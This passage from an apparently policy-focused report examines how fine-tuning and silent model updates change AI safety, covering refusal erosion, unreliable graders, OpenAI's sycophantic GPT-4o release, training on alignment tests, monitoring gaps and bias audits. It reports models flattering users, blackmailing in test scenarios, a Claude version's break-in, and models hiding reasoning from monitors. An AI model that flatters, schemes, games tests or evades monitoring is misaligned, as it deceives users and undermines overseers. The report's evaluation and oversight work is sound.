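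| GPT-4o, insecure code (Betley and colleagues) | 6,000 | Misaligned answers | 0% | 20% |
| Tiny Aya, general instructions (Nikkumbh and colleagues) | 1,800 | Korean answers flagged as harmful | 5.2% | 17.9% |

Most of the rows are only roughly comparable because the models and tests differ, but the two Gemma rows share the same model, method and test. There were more legal examples than medical ones, and they were much longer, so the legal training used more compute, yet it had far less effect on refusals.

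All these runs used very little compute by legal standards. If each of Tiny Aya's 1,800 examples held 300 tokens, three passes over them took about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, a millionth of the Commission's substitute limit for an ordinary general-purpose model. Any limit low enough to cover such a run would also cover nearly every other fine-tune.

The one-third rule is also most lenient for the largest models, yet Betley and colleagues found that emergent misalignment was worse in more capable ones. It was nearly absent in weaker models, while about 50% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned.

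The size of an update matters when everything else stays the same. When Nikkumbh and colleagues applied their Tiny Aya update at a quarter of its strength, flagged Korean answers rose by 4.0 points instead of 12.7. But random changes to the weights as large as the real update had no detectable effect. A company that repeats the same training on the same kind of data can therefore learn something from the size of each update, but a regulator comparing updates from different companies learns much less.

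The content and form of the data are better guides. A reviewer can ask whether the examples show the model deceiving or harming people, whether they include any refusals, and whether they resemble the requests users will send. The starting model matters too, since strong refusals have more room to weaken. But these questions would not have singled out Korean in Tiny Aya's case, and they cannot explain chance differences between runs. The most reliable predictor is a test of the trained model, or of a short trial run before the full training. Nikkumbh and colleagues detected the change with 291 harmful requests. Even a small firm could run a test of that size after every update, though it would need to make the requests in each language its customers use.

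## Do tests at each update catch the harm?

All four views depend on tests. A new review is mostly testing, a change plan sets pass marks in advance, and a deployer that pins a version has to test the next one before switching. A supervisor of the whole organisation checks whether the company's own tests work. A harm that the tests miss can therefore reach users under any of the four.

Frequent updates make testing harder. A test has to finish before the next version is due. Repeating it on the same model also has to give similar results, because otherwise reviewers can't tell a change in the model from random variation. Ideally, the test would reveal harms that nobody thought to list.

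Testing frequent updates requires automation. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeTune, the software behind the clinical assistant in the previous section. SafeTune measures refusals on 4,015 harmful requests from seven sets. A person who spent two minutes on each answer would need 134 hours to grade one version, so keeping up with Cursor's five-hour cycle would take 27 people working without a break. Developers therefore have other models grade the answers, which saves time but adds another source of error.

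### Identical training, different scores

A safety score can depend on details that should not matter. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two public collections of harmless instructions, each with 14,624 examples. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details such as the order of the examples. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data, which, with some extra runs, gave them 150 versions. Each version received 440 harmful requests covering 44 kinds of risk, and an automatic grader counted how many it fulfilled.

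Fine-tuning on these collections made both models fulfil more harmful requests, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests after four passes, depending on the seed. The two resulting models differed by about 40 requests, though a developer would describe them identically.

Some of this variation comes from the measurement. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same version five times at a temperature of 0.7, the score varied between runs, and it varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Testers can deal with this by averaging repeated tests. But the scores also differed between seeds at a temperature of zero, which removes the randomness from the answers, so the models themselves were different.

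A regulator who approves a training recipe after seeing one good run has learned about only one of the models the recipe can produce. The developer still has to test the version it releases. It could also train several versions and keep the one with the best score, which is sensible if that version really is safer but misleading if it scored well by luck. If an unsafe version has a one-in-five chance of passing the test, a developer that trains five such versions has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. Testing the chosen version again with new requests would usually reveal that its first score was luck.

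Setting the temperature to zero makes a test easier to repeat but can make it less realistic. The Llama versions fulfilled more harmful requests on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral versions showed no clear difference. A deployer should test at the setting its product uses, even if that means running the test several times.

Counting fulfilled requests also does not measure how harmful the answers are. The grader marked two of Fraser and colleagues' models as having fulfilled the same request for hate speech, though one answer was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

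### When the grader misreads the answer

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), members of the same Canadian research group, looked more closely at the graders in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets, with four training settings for each, and gave the resulting models 1,840 harmful requests from four sources. Their main grader was Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content.

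One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice school science questions, so the models learned to reply with a single letter. Some then did the same with harmful requests. For example, a model might answer "C" when asked how to commit a crime. Such a reply gives no help with the crime, but Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. For the smaller Qwen model, the share of answers it flagged rose from 27.0% before training on ARC to 48.7% afterwards. A company that trusted the grader could have rejected a harmless update, or spent weeks repairing refusals when the fault was that the model could no longer hold a conversation.

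A tester can catch this by reading a sample of answers or by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score, since incoherent answers usually have high perplexity. Neither check shows how the model behaves in its real job. If a product asks multiple-choice questions, its developer should also test harmful requests in that form. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work showing that models which refuse an open request will often comply when they have to choose from a list.

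Graders can also disagree about coherent answers, because they count different things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which flags harmful answers, with a grader that checks only whether the model complied. The second grader usually gave higher scores, since a model can respond to a dangerous question by explaining the risks, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. When the smallest Llama model was fine-tuned on general instructions, the share of harmful answers often fell during training while the share of requests it complied with rose, so a developer could honestly report either trend.

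### Benchmarks that disagree

The choice of requests matters as much as the choice of grader. After training on school mathematics, the larger Llama model in the same study gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one benchmark and more on another. Llama Guard graded the answers on both benchmarks, so the opposite results came from the requests.

Seth and colleagues found a much larger gap in a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark and 22.1% in another. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. They scored the first benchmark with a trained grader and the second with a program that looks for stock phrases at the start of an answer. The program can miss refusals that are worded unusually. A hospital that had run only one of these benchmarks would have been either fairly reassured or alarmed, depending on which it ran.

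Averaging several benchmarks makes one freak result less likely to change the conclusion. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and the refusal rate averaged across all seven benchmarks fell in 15 of 16 cases. The same programming data lowered it by 64.5 points in a small Llama model and by 0.3 points in a Qwen model. They trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference, but 64 points is far more than the variation between random seeds in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. A customer that fine-tunes a successor model on the same data therefore can't rely on the safety results from the old model.

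An average can also hide the score on the one benchmark that resembles the product's real use. A deployer needs to see each score separately and set its pass mark before testing. Otherwise, the deployer will be tempted to rely on the best score.

### A lending model that passed the general tests

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help a lender judge credit risk. It got better at the job, with its decision-quality score rising from 0.341 to 0.524. On general harmful requests its refusal rate fell from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop that many lenders would accept. They then tried prompts designed to draw it into unfair lending:

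| Version | General harmful requests refused | Unfair-lending prompts refused | Answers citing sex, religion or similar | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After two repairs | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The fall to zero was small, because the original model had refused hardly any of these prompts. Seth and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, but all the lending percentages would fit a set of 24. In that case, refusals would have fallen from two to none, which could easily be chance. Biased justifications would have risen from 16 to 23, which is less likely to be chance and more worrying for a lender.

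The original model was already unfit for this work, and the general tests did not reveal it. Checking only for a drop from the previous version would have detected little, because a refusal rate of 8.3% can fall by at most 8.3 points. For a harm like this, the lender needs to test the model against a fixed standard as well as against the previous version.

The last row of the table is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on general tests. After the repairs, the model refused more general harmful requests than the original and made better decisions, but it still gave biased reasons more often than before fine-tuning. If the lender had looked only at the general score, it would have concluded that the repaired model was the safest of the three.

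A specialist in lending law could have predicted this risk and written the prompts to test for it. Testing this way costs less than a lawsuit and is probably the best use of a small firm's testing budget, but it works only for harms that a specialist can foresee.

### How flattery got through OpenAI's checks

OpenAI had the staff and money to run far more tests than a lender could, yet it still released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It had discussed the risk of such flattery, called sycophancy, for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI had not yet turned any of that work into a release test.

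The update combined several changes, including new uses of customer feedback, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the chatbot more prone to flattery.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose training rewards each answer with a mix of a quality score and a user-approval score. An honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w*, then

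honest = 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.6*w* = 0.8 − 0.2*w*

flattering = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Training favours the honest answer as long as *w*, the weight of approval, is below 0.4. Suppose three separate changes each add 0.15 to *w*. Training would still favour honesty after any one or two of them, so tests of the individual changes would find nothing wrong. All three together bring *w* to 0.45, and training begins to favour flattery.

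OpenAI did test the combined model, and those results were good too. But one of the tests was a trial with a small group of users, which is a poor way to detect flattery because it measures whether people enjoy the answers. OpenAI said in its first statement, which a user reproduced on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer trial might have helped, but a company that updates its model every few weeks can't easily run one for months.

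Some of the expert testers did feel that the model was slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could affect many conversations within a few days.

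Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

The promise to act on testers' judgement is the most useful of these, because people can notice a problem that no existing test covers. But experienced testers will also feel uneasy about some good updates, and a company that stopped for every complaint would leave users with older faults for longer. A reasonable compromise is to delay the release for a few days while someone writes a test for whatever is bothering the testers. If OpenAI had asked its testers what felt off and then compared how often the old and new versions agreed with a mistaken user, it might well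 have found the problem.

The closest parallel from 2026 is the line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April and removed four days later. That fault was much milder and affected performance, but in both cases the company had tested the change without testing for what went wrong. With GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI's tests did reveal worse results on self-harm, but the company still had to decide how much they mattered, and it released the model anyway.

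### Training on the test

When a test reveals an alignment fault, trying to fix it by training the model on similar cases can improve the test score while leaving much of the fault in place.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a test that puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. They trained it further on several kinds of data:

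| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with good behaviour and the reasons for it | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training data look quite unlike the test. This training still improved the model's test results as much as 28 times as much training on test-like cases. The model also did better on a separate set of automated audits covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases had not improved the results of such audits.

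The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten the advice in each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in a product. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

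Training on the test can leave a model largely unfixed and also make its test score misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test situations and 20% of all others, so the test score is a fair guide to the rest. If the developer trains on cases like those in the test, the figures might become 1% and 18%. The model is only slightly safer, but the score understates the failure rate elsewhere by a factor of 18. Before relying on a good alignment score, a reviewer should ask whether the developer trained on anything resembling the test, and keep some tests that the developer has never seen.

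Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. In one experiment this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not resemble the test. In another, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. If these methods work reliably, a developer could make a model safer in situations its tests don't cover.

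OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives less encouraging evidence. It reports an experiment in March 2026 with a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. On multiple-choice questions close to those documents, the first version did best and the second worst. On more realistic tests of conversation and of work with tools, the first two versions did not differ consistently, and on one benchmark the second behaved better than the first.

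The two results don't flatly contradict each other. Anthropic wrote documents about the particular character it wanted and combined them with other safety training. OpenAI used another team's general stories and left out safety training to isolate the stories' effect. Still, a reviewer can't assume that training of this kind will carry over just because it did at one company.

A fault may be easier to fix when it is well understood. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. An operator that finds one of these failures in an update now has a reasonable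 chance of fixing it properly. But all ten failures already had benchmarks, and OpenAI's release process had none for sycophancy in April 2025.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* had appeared seven months earlier, so the company evidently did not regard the problem as solved. In its October review, METR had also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

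### What monitoring finds, and how late

Tests before release will miss some harms, so operators also monitor models after release. Real users far outnumber testers and ask things that no tester thought of. OpenAI recognised the flattery within two days of completing the release, after its whole testing process had failed to stop it. Monitoring worked quickly because the change affected ordinary conversations, where people could see it.

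Biased lending would take much longer to discover. Applicants see only their own results, so nobody complains about a pattern. Suppose an update leads a lender to reject 30% of women and 25% of men with similar finances. The lender needs about 1,250 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard. At 100 applications a week, split equally, that takes 25 weeks. A lender that updates its model every month will have released five more versions by then. Before release, the lender could have tested the model in a day on a few thousand matched pairs of invented applications, with each pair differing only in the applicant's sex.

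Early monitoring also misses harms that build up slowly. Someone who comes to depend on a chatbot for emotional support may rate every conversation highly for months. To notice the dependence, an operator would have to follow the same people over time, which is slower than counting complaints and raises privacy questions.

Sometimes a search misses an incident even though the records exist. Anthropic's first search for security incidents relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the search missed the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. After staff found that incident in August, Anthropic searched much more widely and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Few deployers could afford a search of that size, and many don't keep such complete records.

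Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. Developers often look for deception by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activations. Customers of a hosted model normally can't access its activations, so they would have to rely on the provider to monitor them.

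Operators can use the problems they find after release to improve the next round of tests. OpenAI built one test of deception from ChatGPT conversations, after removing details that could identify the users. It chose conversations in which models tended to deceive, had the new model write the next reply, and used another model to check the new model's reasoning for signs of deception. A bank or hospital could do something similar on a small scale by turning each serious complaint into a test case. Such a test would not protect the first people affected by a new kind of harm, but it would make a later update less likely to bring the same harm back unnoticed.

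## Can customers and regulators tell that a model has changed?

Many of the duties described so far, such as the EU's new conformity assessment and California's new public report, begin when a model changes. The company that makes the change knows about it and can comply, but a hospital or employer that rents the model may not know, and a regulator that sees no change has no reason to ask questions. Likewise, if an outside auditor tests a model in March and the provider changes it in May, the audit still looks valid to anyone who doesn't know about the change.

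### An early dispute about ChatGPT

By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences. The June version of GPT-4 was worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that ran without editing.

A rebuttal, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, although neither can tell whether a number is prime. When the rebuttal added 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". The code result was also due to the test's design. The June version put extra text around its code, and the test counted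 only whether the output ran directly, not whether the code was correct.

So the comparison showed a change in behaviour, but not a loss of ability. That distinction doesn't help a company whose software feeds the model's output straight into another program, because the extra text would break that program. The comparison also used two dated snapshots, which customers could tell apart. It is harder to find out whether a provider has changed what it serves under a single name.

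### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if the provider does not disclose it with a named version and a date. To measure how much outsiders can learn, they scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions cover topics such as version names, change notices and safety reports. They used four further questions to score seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, which run models for customers.

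The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. They did well on publishing information and badly on connecting it to the model a customer actually uses:

| What an outsider can find | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Identifiers that contain a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to call a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias stands for | 2 |
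| Safety results tied to a snapshot customers can call | 1, in part |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

OpenAI's forty-page safety document for GPT-5 covers systems named gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the document does not specify which results apply to it. OpenAI plans to switch that snapshot off on December 11, 2026, after which customers can no longer test it through the standard API.

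Anthropic earned the only partial pass. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust Anthropic that the model answering them is the one in the report.

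Even a documented change can be hard to notice. DeepSeek documented the ten releases behind the alias deepseek-chat, but customers' software went on calling the same name. If a bank's risk file recorded only that staff had "tested deepseek-chat", without a date, nobody could later tell which version they had tested.

Chatbots are harder to track than APIs. None of the seven developers that run both discloses which dated model snapshot its chatbot uses at a given time. A regulator who sees harmful advice in a public chatbot therefore can't assume that a business using the same company's API has the same problem.

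One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each one. Abraham and Bucknall measured only what outsiders can see, so a company could keep excellent internal records and still score zero on a question. Meta ranked last partly because access to its API was restricted during the study. The zero for verification is more reliable than the rankings, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples and found none.

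### Detecting a change from one token

If the provider doesn't announce a change, a customer can look for it by sending the same request every day. Comparing the written answers is slow and expensive, because they vary even when the model hasn't changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper method that tracks the model's log probabilities.

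Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives its most likely next tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. Most updates alter many or all of the model's weights, so they usually change these log probabilities even for a meaningless prompt.

Identical requests return slightly different numbers, as in Usama and Qadir's reruns of an unchanged model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average several samples from each period and calculate

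*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

Suppose three candidate tokens had means of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 last week and −0.6, −1.3 and −2.5 this week. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so *S* is 0.1. To test whether this is just noise, a computer shuffles all the samples into two random groups, recalculates *S*, and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.1 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

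Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models in the laboratory. Their method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It distinguished altered models from originals with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for retesting them on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing the text of longer answers. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 with their method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text comparison. LoRA updates were harder to detect because they changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did over the same number of steps.

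Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months of monitoring. Open models accounted for 34 of the changes, though their users might expect stability because the weights are public. A company that runs an open model for its customers can still change the precision, the software or the model file.

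The count probably leaves out many small changes. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and far above its usual level. An *S* of 1.0 means the probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, and the method can detect much smaller shifts in the laboratory. They saw no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they could have missed smaller ones.

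Chauvin and colleagues also couldn't find out what had changed. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, which suggests a superficial fix. A new safety filter, a different chip and a secretly inserted backdoor could all produce the same alarm. They asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

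Providers can also block this kind of monitoring or fake its results. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. A dishonest provider could recognise the prompt "x" and return the old log probabilities, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

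Customers whose provider returns no log probabilities have to rerun tests to detect changes. One public project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day, but its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that for a model it depends on, but monitoring hundreds of models this way would be too expensive for a volunteer.

### A bias audit repeated after a year

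An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether an earlier audit still holds. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether audit results last by running the same bias audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in total.

In each request, a model read a pitch for a new company and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. In the main comparison, the pitch was always for the same language-learning tool, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. Some founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and others the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged each of the 216 combinations 25 times.

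Facchini first tested four models in September 2025. By September 2026, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which Facchini had used to access DeepSeek-V3.1, no longer offered that model through its ordinary pay-per-use service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, which refers to a dated snapshot.

In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from the elite universities €16,950 more on average. A year later the gap was €12,966. Facchini reports such gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the amounts. By this measure, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37, which is about four-fifths of its original size. It was 0.38 when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later.

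Other results changed more. In 2025 GPT-4.1 favoured founders with French names over those with white American names (*d* = 0.30), but a year later that preference had disappeared. An employer or investment fund still relying on the 2025 audit would have been looking for a bias that no longer existed.

The evidence for an overall change is stronger than the evidence for a change in any single effect. Facchini tested nine effects together, and chance alone would produce a combined change that large about one time in 200. The fall in the elite-university gap could be due to chance, according to a strict test that allows for the requests having used only 36 names, though it looks significant if every request counts as independent evidence. Facchini also can't tell why GPT-4.1 changed. The 2025 responses did not record which model produced them, so the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 comes from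 the program that sent the requests.

This result doesn't contradict Chauvin and colleagues, who saw no changes at OpenAI. They published nine months before Facchini's second test and looked only for large shifts.

### Why the bias outlasted the audit

The models that replaced the retired ones also favoured elite universities. Facchini found the preference in all 16 runs of the main test, across models from five developers. With six models and six business pitches, the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

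Facchini's explanation is that developers train their models on similar text and in similar ways. That text reflects how investors behaved in the past, when a famous university helped a founder raise money. A new model learns the same pattern, so replacing the old one doesn't remove it. This explanation is plausible, but Facchini did not test it. Testing it would have required training models on different data.

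The audit went out of date because it measured the size and form of the bias in one model on one date. Between DeepSeek's old model and its successor, the bias mostly moved from the amount offered to the decision whether to fund. Among funded founders, the gap between the amounts offered to elite founders and to others fell from €30,435 to €9,403. But the old model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and the new one funded them 33 points more often. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a big improvement.

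The choice of measure can also create an apparent change. Between Mistral's old and new models, the gap in euros fell from €24,084 to €19,691, while *d* more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51. The new model's offers varied much less, so a smaller gap in euros counted as a larger effect. An audit that gave only one of these figures could show either a decline or a steep rise, depending on which it used.

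Some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. The gap for Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, but Facchini repeated each model only once, which is too little to show how much a model's results normally vary. Facchini also developed most of the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. A preference for elite universities isn't necessarily unlawful or even unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic. Facchini chose this preference because it was large enough to track, and showing that a smaller or less common bias persists would be harder.

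### Notice periods and one-year audits

A customer could prepare for most of these changes if providers announced them early enough. Facchini compared the minimum notice that suppliers promise with what they gave:

| Supplier | Promised minimum | Notice given for one model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Mistral Large 2411) |
| Google | None for stable models | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
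| Anthropic | 60 days | 61 days (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found (DeepSeek-V3.1) |

The Anthropic example comes from the company's own list of retirements, which also gives each current model an earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. The dates are tentative, but they let a customer choose a model that will probably last as long as an audit. A customer that starts using a model ten months after release usually has only about two months before that date.

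Facchini found that OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5, according to its list. ChatGPT users can get much less notice. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two other models would leave ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API (OpenAI, 2026). Later that year, it gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model release notes*.

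A redirect can make an audit obsolete even sooner than a retirement can. Facchini tested Gemini 3.7 Flash on September 14, 2026. From October 8, Google sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's responses did not show it. An audit done on the day of Facchini's test would have been out of date 24 days later, although the customer's software would have kept working as before.

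New York City allows much longer. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to ETO AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. The city's guidance, NYC DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), makes the employer, not the company that built the tool, responsible for getting the audit done.

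Suppose an auditor checks an employer's CV-screening tool, which runs on GPT-4.1, on October 1, 2026. The employer can rely on the audit until October 2027. OpenAI switches GPT-4.1 off on January 14, 2027, so for about 70% of that period the audit would describe a model the tool no longer uses. The city's guidance doesn't mention a new audit when a tool's model changes. The employer must publish the audit's date and data source, but the guidance doesn't require the model's version.

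Even the one-year rule depends on enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If the city has trouble telling whether an employer has an audit, it is unlikely to notice that a supplier has replaced the model.

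### Contracts that restrict testing

Customers usually can't rely on their contracts for protection. Facchini read the public terms of five developers and Together AI and found no clause that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes. All six companies reserve the right to change or end the service. Anthropic's 60-day promise is in its documentation, not its commercial terms, so the company could shorten it by editing a web page. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which Facchini did not see.

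The terms can also discourage customers and researchers from checking for themselves. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking. Cohere bans it explicitly, although it had the highest percentage score for transparency on applicable questions. The other five forbid customers to use the service to build competing products, and the wording is broad enough that a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing test results.

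Developers have a legitimate reason for such clauses, since a rival could use a model's answers to train its own. But the clauses can also affect testing. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a competing-product clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. University researchers have much less money than OpenAI for a legal dispute.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the provider. But a strict ban on commercial motives might exclude the auditors whom New York employers hire, because they are paid for their work. If testers had to notify the provider beforehand, it could prepare for the test, so it would be better to let them do so afterwards.

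### Version records and content hashes

The simplest technical remedy is to include in each response a record of the model that produced it. Facchini recommends listing the model name the customer requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint, a code that changes when the system does. A customer could store these records with its decisions. If a rejected job applicant complained a year later, the employer would know which version had assessed the application. Customers could also have seen Google's redirect in the first response after the switch.

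Customers and regulators can't tell from a model's name alone whether the model has changed. During the five weeks in which Claude Fable 5.1's results changed, every response included the same model name. A useful fingerprint would have to cover the system prompt, filters and numerical precision as well as the weights.

Providers may object that this would reveal trade secrets. A hash largely avoids this, because it shows that a system prompt or filter has changed without revealing its text. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already identifies each version by a hash of its contents and lets customers keep calling old versions. An auditor can record the hash and use it later to confirm that the model is the same. Together AI is the only one of the seven that publishes the numerical precision of its models. These measures are clearly practical, since at least one company already takes each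 of them, though a host that mostly serves open models has fewer secrets to protect than OpenAI or Google.

A hash changes completely whether the provider has fixed a typing error or replaced the whole model, so it doesn't show how much a change matters. Large providers may also run the same model on several kinds of hardware, and customers would then see the hash switch back and forth. Providers could instead use separate hashes for the weights, the instructions and filters, and the hardware. An employer could then order a new bias test when the weights, instructions or filters changed, and run only a quick check when the hardware changed.

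Security is a better reason for keeping some details private, at least for a while. If a provider immediately announces that it has changed a filter, attackers know that it has just closed a hole, and they can look for similar holes in services that haven't closed theirs. The component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose would allow a delay, because the provider would have a fixed period in which to disclose a change. The provider could also tell a regulator immediately and the public a few weeks later.

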